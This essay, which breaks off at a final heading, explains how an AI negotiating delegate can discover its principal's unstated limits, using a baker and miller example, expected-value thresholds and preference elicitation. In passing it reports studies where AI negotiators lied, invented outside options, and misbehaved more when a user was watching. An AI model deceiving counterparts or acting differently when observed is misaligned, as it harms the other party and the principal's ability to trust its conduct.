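# How an AI negotiator can find out the limits its principal has not stated

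## What an unstated limit is and what it costs to miss one

An AI negotiator is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that bargains with another party for a person or a firm. Products already in use include Pine AI, which negotiates bills and pursues customer-service complaints by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability; *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions both. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade second-hand goods for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy, what prices to seek and what negotiating style to use. The models then traded without consulting anyone.

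The principal is the person or firm that the AI system negotiates for, and the delegate is the AI system. The counterpart is the other party, or whoever negotiates for that party. Economists would call the delegate an agent, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers anyone who acts for someone else in some domain of decisions. Computer scientists use "agent" for almost any program that acts by itself, so "delegate" is less ambiguous.

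Principals usually tell a delegate what to get but seldom mention what it must not do to get it. Lawyers have long experience with having someone carry out a task on imperfect instructions, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes as a concern that agency law and computer science share.

### The baker and the miller

Nadia owns a bakery. For nine years she has bought flour from the same miller, spending 52,000 euros a year. This time she asks an AI delegate to renew the contract, and her only instruction is to cut the price. The delegate then learns that the miller has just lost his largest customer. If it presses him on this, it will save Nadia an extra 3,000 euros.

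Nadia may or may not have a limit against that sort of thing. If she has one, she would count the breach as a net loss of 20,000 euros, after subtracting the 3,000 she saved. These figures are illustrative.

If only price matters, the delegate should press the miller. Much research on automated bargaining takes this view. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement, treats as its central question whether such agents advance their principals' economic interests. It compares their deals with a game-theoretic equilibrium, which specifies when the parties should agree, on what form of contract, and how they should divide the surplus. By that measure, a delegate that spares the miller has simply given up 3,000 euros.

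### Limits and preferences

A side constraint, or limit for short, is something the principal would not want done or agreed to for the gains at stake. A good enough price outweighs a preference. Nadia likes her flour on Tuesdays, but she would take it on Thursdays for 500 euros off, so Tuesday delivery is a preference. The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought people's rights rule out certain acts towards them, even where one violation would prevent several others of the same kind. Nadia's limits count because she holds them, whether or not they rest on anyone's rights.

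Limits also add up differently from preferences. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, an overview of open problems in automated negotiation by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, gives the example of organs for transplant. Many people find it repugnant to pay for an organ, so a deal that mixes money with such a "sacred" value can seem much worse to them than the separate values of the money and the organ would suggest.

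Some limits concern the terms of the deal, and others concern the delegate's conduct while it bargains. Baarslag and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between a negotiating system's objectives (what it should achieve) and its principles (how it should achieve it), and they hold the user responsible for both. They also note that people's willingness to accept an agreement depends partly on how the parties reached it. Nadia could get the same contract at the same price through two different negotiations and be content with only one of them.

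Limits also differ in what they protect. A relational limit protects the relationship with this counterpart, and a reputational limit protects what other people think of the principal. An ethical limit would still hold if Nadia never dealt with the miller again and nobody else found out.

| | On the terms of the deal | On conduct while bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A clause that lets Nadia drop the miller at a week's notice | Reminding him that he has just lost his largest customer |
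| Reputational | A discount on condition that he stops supplying the small bakery across the street | Haggling over trifles for so long that other suppliers hear of it |
| Ethical | A price he can meet only by paying his drivers less than the legal wage | Inventing a rival offer |

The rows overlap, so a single case can belong in more than one. Pressing the miller might damage nine years of good relations, and Nadia might also think it wrong to profit from a man's bad luck. One participant in Project Deal gave a reason that was both relational and reputational when he said he would be trading with coworkers, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". It is unclear whether this was a limit, because the interview as Anthropic prints it does not show whether he would have dropped it for an extra fifty dollars.

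Breaches of conduct are hard to spot afterwards because the contract looks the same. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and counts misconduct separately from payout. Misconduct towards the counterpart, such as threatening to turn to other buyers when the game had none, did not correlate with payout. It was roughly twice as common when a simulated user took part in the conversation, even if that user sent only neutral stock phrases.

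*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models on realistic negotiation scenarios, reports that across 3,270 runs the side that lied more tended to take more, by about 3.2 percentage points of the joint gain for each additional lie per message. The side with the better reputation score tended to take less. These are associations, so the lying may not have caused the larger share. The result does not necessarily conflict with that of Pan and colleagues, because some of what they count as misconduct is confusion that gains nothing, such as misstating how far the other side has moved. Both results are a problem for a principal who sees only the final price, because she cannot detect misconduct that leaves the price unchanged and will mistake misconduct that improves it for good work.

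### Three kinds of silence

Nadia did not say what the delegate may do with the miller's troubles. If she has a limit there, her silence has three possible explanations.

A principal may have a limit that she could state if asked but hasn't, because it seemed too obvious to mention or because she was thinking only about the price. Language models miss many requirements of this kind. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated phone-assistant tasks, each with requirements that the user had not stated but would expect the assistant to meet. One of their examples is a request to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, where the assistant should first remove internal comments on pricing strategy. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks.

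That figure is a poor guide to how often a delegate goes wrong today, because stronger models have appeared since, the assistants could not ask the user anything, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. How they selected requirements matters more for Nadia. Two independent experts reviewed every task, partly to remove expectations peculiar to its author. The remaining requirements were things that more or less everyone expects, whereas Nadia's feelings about the miller may be peculiar to her.

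The usual remedy for an unstated limit is for the principal to state it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents with underspecified tasks, found that unclear constraints weaken compliance and that agents seldom ask about them. It advises users to state their constraints before they delegate, though this advice is an inference from the findings and the study did not test it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a gap between specification and execution that remains even then. A principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether that commitment holds depends on how the delegate interprets it during the negotiation.

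The advice also assumes that Nadia knows what to say. She may have a tacit limit, which she cannot state as a rule but would recognise in a concrete case. She might sincerely answer "just be decent" if the delegate asked what it must not do, yet she would immediately strike out a mention of the lost customer if it showed her one in a draft message. Baarslag and colleagues note that people often struggle to state their preferences explicitly, even when elicitation methods (procedures for getting at preferences by asking) can extract a coherent ranking of possible agreements from them.

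Or Nadia may not have formed the limit yet. In nine years the miller has perhaps never been at her mercy, so she has never had to think about what she would do if he were. She has no settled view until a case or a question makes her form one, and there is evidence that being asked helps to shape it. Baarslag and colleagues allow that some preferences never settle.

When someone says of a limit "I never put it into words", any of the three may be true. The delegate has only an instruction about price, so it cannot tell which. It must also consider the simplest explanation, that Nadia said nothing because she does not mind.

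### When the delegate may press

The delegate's problem has a simple form. Let *a* stand for a whole course of action, meaning the terms the delegate would sign together with everything it would do to get them, and let *v(a)* be the value of the resulting deal. Number the limits that the principal might have. For each limit *i*, let *zᵢ* be 1 if she really has it and 0 if she does not, and let *bᵢ(a)* be 1 if the course *a* would breach it and 0 otherwise. The delegate should then

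choose *a* to maximise *v(a)*, subject to *zᵢ · bᵢ(a)* = 0 for every *i*.

The delegate has at best a probability *pᵢ* that each limit exists, so it cannot be sure which courses of action breach a real one. If it knew every *zᵢ*, this would be ordinary optimisation under constraints. It would rule out every course that breaches a real limit and take the most valuable of the rest.

In Nadia's case there is one possible limit and there are two courses, to press or to hold off. Write *p* for the probability that she has the limit, *g* for the gain from pressing and *L* for the loss if the delegate breaches a limit she has. Measured against holding off, the results in euros are these:

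| | Nadia has the limit | Nadia has no such limit |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate presses | −20,000 | +3,000 |
| The delegate holds off | 0 | 0 |

The delegate can go wrong in two ways. If it presses and she has the limit, it has missed a limit, and she is 20,000 worse off. If it holds off and she has none, it has observed a needless limit, and she forgoes 3,000. Pressing is worthwhile on average only if

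(1 − *p*) · *g* − *p* · *L* > 0,

which rearranges to *g* > *p* · (*g* + *L*), and so to

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

For Nadia the threshold is 3,000 / 23,000, or 0.13, so the delegate may press if it puts the chance of a limit at one in eight, but not if it puts it at one in seven. Pressing gains 1,850 euros on average at *p* = 0.05 and loses 1,600 at *p* = 0.2. A modest suspicion that Nadia would object is enough to make the delegate hold off, because a breach costs almost seven times what pressing would gain.

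This calculation assumes that *L* is a net figure. If the 20,000 did not already account for the 3,000 saved, the condition would be *p* < *g*/*L*, and the threshold would be 0.15. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in *L*. If Nadia would count the breach as a net loss of 5,000, the threshold would rise to 0.375, and if she would count it as 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.03. The delegate can read *g* off the draft contract, but *L* appears in no document, and Nadia could not supply it either if her limit is tacit or unformed.

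*g* can be smaller than one would expect. In Project Deal, participants who told their delegates to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant advantage in the number of items they sold, the prices they got once their higher asking prices were accounted for, or the prices they paid as buyers. Where toughness gains nothing, the threshold drops to zero, and even the faintest suspicion of a limit should be enough reason to avoid it. But these were colleagues trading belongings at a median price of 12 dollars, so the result may not apply to a miller who badly needs the order.

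The notation fits an unformed limit slightly less well. If a limit is unsaid or tacit, *z* has a definite value and *p* measures the delegate's ignorance of it. But *z* has no value yet when the limit is unformed, so *p* can only mean the chance that Nadia would come to hold the limit once she faced the case. That chance may depend on whether she first faces it in a calm question before the talks or in a bitter phone call from the miller after them.

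### Why a strict limit has no price

The rule puts a price on a strict side constraint, which has none. If Nadia will not exploit the miller's bad luck, she does not weigh her refusal against money, so neither 20,000 euros nor 200,000 is the right figure for it.

Lawyers mark this difference with the terms "property rule" and "liability rule", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Nozick. A property rule protects a claim if nobody may override the holder's choice, even with compensation. Under a liability rule, others may override it if they compensate the holder for the loss. Using the figure *L* for Nadia's limit treats it as though a liability rule protected it. Suppose the delegate presses the miller, and the company behind the delegate learns that Nadia objects and sends her a cheque for 20,000 euros. If she regards the matter as closed, she had an expensive preference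 all along. If she answers that the money is irrelevant, she had a limit, and *L* was only a stand-in for how bad the breach is.

If the delegate took strictness literally and treated *L* as infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the delegate could do nothing that had any chance of breaching a limit. Because some people dislike haggling itself, it could not even ask for a discount, which is the one thing Nadia told it to do.

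Few limits are that strict. Nozick left room for an exception in cases of "catastrophic moral horror", and *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his argument moves without justification from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nadia might well press the miller if the bakery would otherwise close. Her limit is still a limit, not a preference in the sense defined above, because it has to hold only for the gains at stake, which here are 3,000 euros.

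Under this rule, a delegate that is certain of a limit still never breaches it, however large the gain, because *L* is a net loss and *g* / (*g* + *L*) is therefore always less than 1. The rule only lets the delegate accept some risk of breaching a limit by mistake in return for a gain. Even people with absolute scruples accept such risks every day when they drive to work, though they would not run over a stranger for any sum.

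The objection is harder to answer once a delegate serves many principals. As *When LLM Agents Negotiate* observes, automated procurement multiplies systematic errors along with gains. Take 1,000 bakers in Nadia's position, each with a 12 percent chance of having the limit. Under the rule, the delegate presses on behalf of all of them. About 880 save 3,000 euros each, and about 120 suffer a breach that each counts as a loss of 20,000 euros. The average gain is 240 euros, but no baker gets that result, and Nozick objected to this kind of sum on the ground that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. One can reply that all 1,000 faced the same favourable bet beforehand, which is true, but none of them agreed to it. It would be better to find out which bakers have the limit.

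### Four ways to find out

A delegate can ask Nadia for verdicts on invented cases. It might describe a florist's agent that used a grower's money troubles to push down his price, and ask whether that agent went too far. The delegate then has to infer her limit from her judgement of one act in somebody else's business. It can also ask her clarifying questions before the negotiation, such as whether it may use any difficulty the miller turns out to be in. She then states the rule herself, for her own miller, knowing that the delegate will act on her answer. It can infer her limits from past dealings, since nine years of orders and emails may show whether she ever passed up a chance to pressure the miller. Or it can use social norms as defaults, observing the limits that most people in her position would observe until it learns something particular about her.

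## Drawing up the list of limits the principal might have

The delegate can use any of the four methods only after it has thought of a particular act the principal might object to. It needs such an act to build an invented case around, to ask the principal about, to search for in nine years of emails, or to check against social norms. If a limit never occurs to the delegate, the effect is the same as setting *p* to zero, and the delegate would breach that limit whether the gain was 3,000 euros or 30.

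The delegate therefore needs a list of candidates, meaning limits that Nadia might have, including ones she probably does not. The list helps with all three kinds of silence, because she can recognise a named act as off limits or make up her mind about it. She could write the list herself, but research on negotiators suggests that it would be short.

### What people care about when they negotiate

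The Subjective Value Inventory is a questionnaire about how people feel after a negotiation. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, built it from answers to an open question. According to the working-paper version, 103 people (students, Boston residents and professional negotiators) each recalled one business and one personal negotiation and listed everything that had mattered to them. The form had 16 blank lines for each negotiation. People filled in between four and five on average, but their combined answers fell into 20 categories, including money, saving face and religious concerns.

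Part of that gap is harmless, since not everything matters in every negotiation. But moral and religious concerns made up only about 2 percent of the entries on business negotiations, and the people who listed them rated their importance at 6.7 out of 7 on average, the highest of any category. The terms of the agreement averaged 5.4. The 6.7 comes from only about ten entries, and people who bring up a scruple unprompted probably care about it more than most. Still, a concern that people rarely mention can matter a great deal to those who have it, so the delegate should not infer much from Nadia's silence.

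Fifteen members of the Program on Negotiation at Harvard then sorted 40 cards, two for each category, into whatever piles made sense to them. A cluster analysis of the piles gave four factors:

- the outcome, or whether the terms were good;
- the self, which includes saving face and doing the right thing;
- the process, which includes fairness and being listened to;
- the relationship, which includes trust and a good basis for future dealings.

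Curhan and colleagues tested 66 questions on students and kept 16, four for each factor. One of the 16 asks whether you behaved according to your own principles and values.

Scores on the inventory also predict whether people want to work with the same counterpart again. In a course at MIT, 104 business students negotiated a sale of recycling equipment and filled in the inventory. Weeks later they rated their former counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Students who had reported higher subjective value were keener to team up with the same person (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), while the points they had won made no significant difference (0.05). The model explained only 15 percent of the variation in the ratings.

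Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first round got better economic results in the second, even after the analysis controlled for their first-round results. Feeling good about one negotiation may not always help in the next. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites a 2018 article by Becker and Curhan on the "dark side" of subjective value in successive negotiations. According to that article's title, the mechanism is pride and anger.

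These studies measured the feelings of people who did their own bargaining. Nadia will not be bargaining herself, but the miller probably will, and his feelings affect whether he wants to supply her next year. The delegate should therefore consider the questions about process and relationship from his side, and the question about principles from hers, because it acts in her name. The delegate's manner also affects how the miller feels. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that in a competition between AI negotiators, warmer agents left their counterparts with higher subjective value.

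The inventory supplies concerns, and many of them, such as the miller's goodwill, may be preferences for Nadia and not limits.

### Tactics that people object to

For particular acts, the delegate can turn to the SINS scale, short for Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies. Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, asked MBA students to rate the appropriateness of 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale. The ratings fell into five groups, which a questionnaire of 16 items can measure. Kinchin (2023), in *Behind Closed Doors*, a thesis on the ethics of lawyers' negotiations, gives examples of each:

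- traditional competitive bargaining, such as making extreme opening demands or seeming to be in no hurry;
- attacking the opponent's network, for instance by trying to get the other negotiator fired;
- misrepresentation, which includes denying the validity of information the other side has;
- misuse of information, such as paying the other side's associates for it;
- false promises, which the negotiator never means to keep.

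Researchers usually treat competitive bargaining as ethical and the other four groups as questionable. People also judge the tactics differently. Robinson and colleagues found that women tended to be more averse to questionable tactics than men, that people who called themselves competitive were more willing to endorse them, and that judgements differed by nationality and work experience. The delegate therefore cannot remove a tactic from Nadia's list just because most negotiators tolerate it.

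Students who were more willing to endorse such tactics did not directly do better in negotiations, but endorsing a lie is different from telling one. Among the language models in *PieArena*, the side that lied more tended to take more. If such tactics gained nothing, the delegate could avoid them all without asking Nadia, but they may help, and a delegate looking for a better price may well discover them by itself.

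By 2002 Barry, Fulmer and others had added two groups of emotional tactics to the scale, according to *Ethical Marginal Tactics and Developing the Sins Scale* (2003). Cheryl Rivers, whose criticisms Kinchin discusses, objected that the scale covers acts but not omissions, such as withholding information. She also found that a tactic, such as a sincere threat, can be objectionable without being deceptive.

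That is a serious gap in Nadia's case, because the delegate doesn't lie or make a false promise when it presses the miller on his lost customer. A delegate that relied on the scale alone could draw up a good list of deceptions and still leave out the tactic it is about to use.

*Trilemma* (2026), which tests AI agents that act for users, suggests two more possible limits. It measures whether agents disclose personal information, and it also covers misdirection, in which an agent hides its real reason by saying something else that is true. Nadia may forbid lies but not mind misdirection, or she may see little difference between them.

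### From moves to candidates

The list is easier to draw up from the moves the delegate might make than from the principal's values, because a limit matters only if one of those moves would breach it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the moves the delegate is likely to consider, including both the terms it might ask for and what it might do to get them. The draft negotiating plan supplies most of these, and the SINS groups supply some that would otherwise occur to the delegate only once the talks became difficult.
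2. Ask of each move who could be hurt, who could hear of it and what it would do to the next deal. The answers point to ethical, reputational and relational limits.
3. If any answer gives the principal a reason to object, add a candidate that names the act. "Do not mention the lost customer to get a lower price" is usable. "Be fair to the miller" is not, because the delegate would still have to work out what it forbids.
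4. Drop every candidate that no available move would touch. In the earlier notation, limit *i* can go if *bᵢ(a)* = 0 for every course *a* open to the delegate.

The questions in the second step miss acts that harm nobody, stay secret and don't affect the next deal, such as signing a contract on the principal's religious day of rest. The inventory's question about acting on one's own principles covers such cases, so the delegate should also ask it about each move.

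Some moves gain so little that the delegate can skip them without asking the principal whether she would object. It may then be following a limit she doesn't have, but she loses almost nothing and doesn't have to spend time on the question.

### Nadia's dozen

Here is a first list for Nadia, with circumstances invented for the illustration. SVI stands for the Subjective Value Inventory.

| Move | What suggests it | What to do with the candidate |
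|---|---|---|
| Press the miller on his lost customer | The delegate's plan | Keep |
| Invent a rival offer | SINS: misrepresentation | Keep |
| Pay after 90 days instead of 30 | The delegate's plan | Keep |
| Say that Nadia is in no hurry | SINS: competitive bargaining | Drop: the old contract has five months to run, so it is true |
| Promise larger orders she will never place | SINS: false promises | Drop: the delegate has no authority over quantities |
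| Pay a mill hand for the miller's cost figures | SINS: misuse of information | Drop: the delegate has no money to spend |
| Tell his other customers that he is in trouble | SINS: attacking his network | Drop: the delegate can write only to the miller |
| Plead Nadia's private debts | *Trilemma*: disclosure | Drop: the delegate has no access to her accounts |
| Make him stop supplying the bakery across the street | Who could be hurt | Drop: that bakery buys its flour elsewhere |
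| Demand a price he can meet only by underpaying his drivers | Who could be hurt | Drop: an outside haulier delivers at a fixed rate |
| Add a clause that lets her leave at a week's notice | SVI: relationship | Drop: she has no plans to leave, so it gains nothing |
| Haggle over pallet deposits | SVI: process | Drop: it would save 40 euros |

The delegate can give up the 40 euros without knowing what Nadia thinks of haggling. With *L* at 20,000 euros, a 0.2 percent chance that she objects would be enough reason not to haggle over the pallets.

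Three candidates remain. Pressing the miller would hurt him when he is already in difficulty, and he would probably remember it at the next renewal. Inventing a rival offer would trick him into cutting his price. There are few mills in the region, so he could find out with one phone call, and he might never believe Nadia's figures again. The delegate should word the candidate about invented offers narrowly, because Nadia may judge misdirection differently, such as quoting the real list price of a mill that does not deliver to her town.

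The harm from the payment terms is less obvious. If Nadia pays 60 days later, she keeps about 8,500 euros in her account for longer, which saves her roughly 850 euros a year on an overdraft at 10 percent. The miller has just lost his largest customer and cannot spare the cash, so he makes the smaller bakers in town pay on delivery, and they soon learn that Nadia's terms are the reason. Nadia might not mind asking the miller for credit but still not want it if it hurt her reputation among the other bakers. The delegate would not have noticed this if it had considered only the two parties to the contract.

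The delegate may need to restore a candidate limit it dropped. If the miller offers a discount for larger orders and Nadia lets the delegate discuss quantities, the delegate could now make false promises, so it has to go through the list again.

### Common scruples and odd ones

A language model will probably write the first draft of the list. Models learn from text, so they will tend to repeat the scruples that people write about most, such as not inventing a rival offer. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example, reproduces a test item in which a job candidate with no other offers must decide whether to claim one. That models favour common scruples is an inference from how they learn, not a measured result, but people who draw up lists have a similar problem. Kinchin collected 598 negotiation tactics from 55 publications and sorted them. In the first round, 216 concerned the handling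 of information, but only 29 concerned threats or other leverage and 6 concerned where the parties meet. Kinchin raises the possibility that later researchers followed earlier ones.

Questionnaires also miss unusual scruples because of how their questions are chosen. Curhan and colleagues chose their 16 questions partly because the answers correlated strongly with one another. A question that mattered deeply to only one respondent in a hundred would have had little chance of being included. That makes sense for a questionnaire that compares people in general, but Nadia's delegate is looking for limits that may be peculiar to her.

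Suppose that in the fourth year the miller delivered a mouldy batch, replaced it overnight and apologised, and Nadia told him the matter was closed. The delegate finds the old complaint in her files and considers using it to argue for a discount. To Nadia this would be going back on her word, but none of the twelve candidates covers it. The delegate would have done better to ask the three questions about the particular facts it planned to use against the miller. A longer list of general tactics would probably not have helped. How common a scruple is should not decide whether it goes on the list, though it is useful later as a starting probability.

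Each added candidate may catch an unusual limit, but each one put to the principal takes up her time. At a minute each, Nadia's twelve would already take longer than the whole interview in Project Deal. Researchers face the same problem even with willing volunteers. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues, uses a version of the Subjective Value Inventory with only eight questions. A delegate can generate far more candidates than that if it prunes them before speaking to Nadia, who then has to consider only three.

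## Asking for verdicts on invented cases

Nadia may not be able to give the delegate a rule about any of the three candidates left on her list, but she can read a few lines about what someone else's agent did and say whether it went too far.

The method has five steps.

1. Write a short, concrete case around the act. For example: "A florist has bought roses from the same grower for nine years. Her agent learns that his largest customer has just gone under. It writes to him that he clearly needs the order, and gets 3,000 euros off the year's price."
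2. Ask whether the principal would have objected if the agent had been hers.
3. Change one feature, keep the rest word for word, and ask again.
4. Fit a simple model to the answers, so that it predicts her verdict on cases she has not seen.
5. Ask next about the case whose verdict is hardest to predict. Stop when the model is fairly sure about every move the delegate might make, or when the principal has had enough.

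The wording of the question in step 2 affects the answer. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports an experiment on dilemmas in which harming some people would help others. People leaned further towards the sacrifice when asked what they would do (3.93 on average) than when asked what was right (3.41). Nadia's delegate needs to know what she would not want done in her name, so it should ask neither question.

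Step 3 shows where a limit begins. Suppose Nadia objects to the letter but not to an agent that knows about the lost customer, says nothing and waits for the grower to lower his price. Then she objects to mentioning the lost customer, and the delegate can still wait for a lower price.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, write much the same loop as an algorithm. Their version shows a person two cases at a time and asks which she prefers, but the loop also works with plain objections. The usual model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Let *xⱼ* be 1 if feature *j* is present in the case and 0 if it is not, let *wⱼ* be its weight, and let *s* be the saving in thousands of euros. Then

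log( *P*(Nadia objects) / *P*(she does not) ) = *w₀* + *w₁x₁* + … + *wₖxₖ* − *λs*.

The left side is zero when both verdicts are equally likely. Each weight measures how much a feature adds to the case for objecting, and *λ* measures how much each thousand euros takes away from it.

There are two common rules for picking the next case. One takes the case for which the model's prediction is closest to 50-50. The other keeps many sets of weights that all fit the answers so far and takes, roughly, the case on which their predictions differ most. Keswani and colleagues compared both rules with random selection, using simulated people whose true weights they knew. Both rules did better than random selection while the simulated people's preferences stayed the same. When preferences changed after 20 or 30 comparisons and the cases had ten features, random selection often did as well or better, because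 the old answers led the rules to pick less useful cases. With five features and an early change, the second rule could recover within about ten comparisons, but Nadia may only have patience for a dozen.

### A limit or a price

The saving is the most useful feature to vary. Suppose the delegate describes a baker in another town whose agent pressed her miller, and changes only what she saved:

| The other baker's saving, in euros | If Nadia treats the act as barred | If Nadia has a price |
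|---|---|---|
| 500 | Objects | Objects |
| 3,000 | Objects | Objects |
| 6,000 | Objects | "Fine" |
| 10,000 | Objects | "Fine" |

If she objects at 500, 3,000 and 10,000 euros, she treats pressing the miller as barred. If she gives way at 6,000, she was pricing it, and her price lies somewhere between 3,000 and 6,000. In the model, the price is the saving at which either verdict is equally likely:

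*s\** = (*w₀* + *w₁x₁* + … + *wₖxₖ*) / *λ*.

If the weights add up to 3 and *λ* is 0.5, the price is 6,000 euros. As *λ* approaches zero, the price grows without bound, which is how this kind of model represents a strict limit.

Nadia would object in both columns, since the delegate stands to save only 3,000 euros, but whether she treats the act as barred or only puts a price on it changes *L*, the loss from a breach. If her price is 6,000 euros, a breach that saves 3,000 leaves her 3,000 worse off, rather than 20,000. The delegate may then press if the probability that she minds is below 0.5, instead of below 0.13. A delegate that thinks there is one chance in four that she minds should hold off if she would treat the act as barred, and press if she would only put a price on it.

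The delegate should not go far above 10,000 euros, which is already almost a fifth of what Nadia spends on flour in a year. It should also present the sums out of order, with other cases in between. If Nadia has just refused 500 and then 3,000, she can tell that the sums are rising, and she may refuse 10,000 only to stay consistent.

A weighted sum describes some people's judgments poorly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Many used rules. Some ignored the number of dependants once both patients had at least one. One participant went by the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Several worried about fairness, which can be a constraint for one person and a tie-breaker for another. Keswani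 and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to the answers of simulated people who followed if-then rules, and found that cleverly chosen cases worked little or no better than random ones.

A limit is an if-then rule: if a deal involves a certain act, Nadia will reject it however much money it saves. To find out whether she has such limits, the delegate should fit two models to her verdicts, one in which enough money outweighs any act and one in which some acts are barred at any price. It can then ask her about a case on which the two models differ, such as one in which a possibly barred act would bring a large saving.

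### How much one verdict is worth

Suppose the delegate starts with a probability of 0.30 that Nadia has a limit against pressing the miller, and that her verdicts are right 80 percent of the time. In other words, she objects to 80 percent of such cases if she has the limit and calls 80 percent of them fine if she has none. Both figures are illustrative. If she objects to the florist's agent, Bayes' rule gives

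*p* = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

The calculation is simpler in odds. They start at 3 to 7, each objection multiplies them by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and each "fine" divides them by 4.

| Nadia's verdicts | Odds of a limit | Probability | Average result of pressing, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | −3,900 |
| One objection | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | −11,500 |
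| Two independent objections | 48 to 7 | 0.87 | −17,100 |
| One "fine" | 3 to 28 | 0.10 | +770 |

The delegate would hold off at 0.30 anyway, so an objection does not change what it does. A single "fine" does, because it lowers the figure to 0.10, below the threshold of 0.13. So the mistake to worry about is a "fine" from someone who does have the limit.

One "fine" is only just enough for the delegate to press. It suffices only if Nadia's verdicts are right more than about 74 percent of the time. If they were right only 70 percent of the time, one "fine" would leave the probability at 0.16, and the delegate would need a second.

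The table also assumes that the two objections are independent. If Nadia just remembers her first answer and repeats it, the probability stays at 0.63. So the second case should have a different setting, and she should preferably read it on a different day.

### Imagined choices and real ones

Nadia loses nothing by condemning a florist's agent. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested what people do when scruples cost them money. They gave 20 participants £20 each, which they could spend over 20 rounds to soften or stop painful electric shocks to someone else. Whatever they kept could be multiplied by up to ten. The participants believed they were watching the shocks live, but the video was a recording and the victim was working with the experimenters. Participants kept an average of £12.52, while another 26 people who only read a description said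 they would keep an average of £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent expected real stakes to make people more protective of the victim.

The gap narrowed as the imagined version became more detailed. In the fullest version, 15 people met the victim, felt a sample shock themselves and went through all 20 rounds with imaginary money. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from what people kept when the money was real. For Nadia, this suggests setting the case in a bakery, using the real saving on offer, and showing her the letter the agent would send.

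Making a case more realistic does not always help. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes experiments in which people judged whether someone should press a button, and their answers depended on whether the target was a player in a game show or a member of the audience. This effect ran one way in an imagined case about trains, the opposite way in an imagined game show, and the first way again when the researchers staged the game show. The outlandish train case therefore predicted judgements in the real game show better than the imagined game show did. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* found that people spent longer on dilemmas from historical events than on stock philosophical ones and took them more seriously. In the Covid-19 experiment, though, how realistic people found a dilemma did not predict their answers. A case about a bakery will probably hold Nadia's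 attention, but it may not change her verdict.

FeldmanHall and colleagues compared different groups of people, but a delegate needs to know whether one person's verdicts predict that same person's reactions. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) examined this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They based their experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the laboratory, 192 students had 20 seconds to decide whether to redirect a painful shock from a cage of five mice to a cage with one. (No mouse received a shock.) Sixteen percent declined to redirect the shock, compared with 34 percent of students who only read about the situation.

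The 192 students had also judged ten imagined dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Those judgements did not predict what the students did in the laboratory, but they predicted how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it. The second finding may matter more to a delegate, because discomfort is closer to what *L* measures than behaviour under a 20-second timer is. No student judged the mouse case in the abstract before facing it, so the experiment cannot show whether a verdict on the same act would have predicted behaviour better.

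Later results are somewhat more favourable to imagined cases. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, retested 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier. They now decided which of the other participants' one-dollar bonuses to destroy, and their earlier answers predicted their choices to a statistically significant degree. The link may still be weak, however, and each decision-maker's own bonus was safe, so nobody was tempted, whereas Nadia stands to gain.

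In another experiment, people decided which human volunteers would receive a shock. *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* (Bostyn) describes the link between their imagined and real choices as "very modest". After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, the participants had to choose again. Many reversed their decision, some of them to spread the pain fairly, and the first choice did not predict the second. Invented cases should therefore include the history between the parties. If the delegate presses the miller this year, Nadia's verdict on a florist who pressed her grower once is a poor guide to whether she would accept pressing the miller again next year.

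It is debatable whether a person's real choices or their imagined ones show their limits. Some of those who kept most of their £20 may have wished afterwards that they had kept less. Nadia will not be at the table, and she may want her delegate to act on what she thinks in a calm moment, even if she would give in if she were there. If so, the gap between imagined and real choices is a weaker reason to doubt her verdicts.

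If people do object too readily to imagined acts, the delegate should give an objection less weight than a "fine". Suppose that people with the limit object to 95 percent of such cases, and people without it still object to half. One objection then raises the probability that the principal has the limit from 0.30 only to 0.45, while one "fine" lowers it to 0.04. The tendency to object therefore makes permission more trustworthy, and the delegate needs permission before it can press.

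### Answers that change

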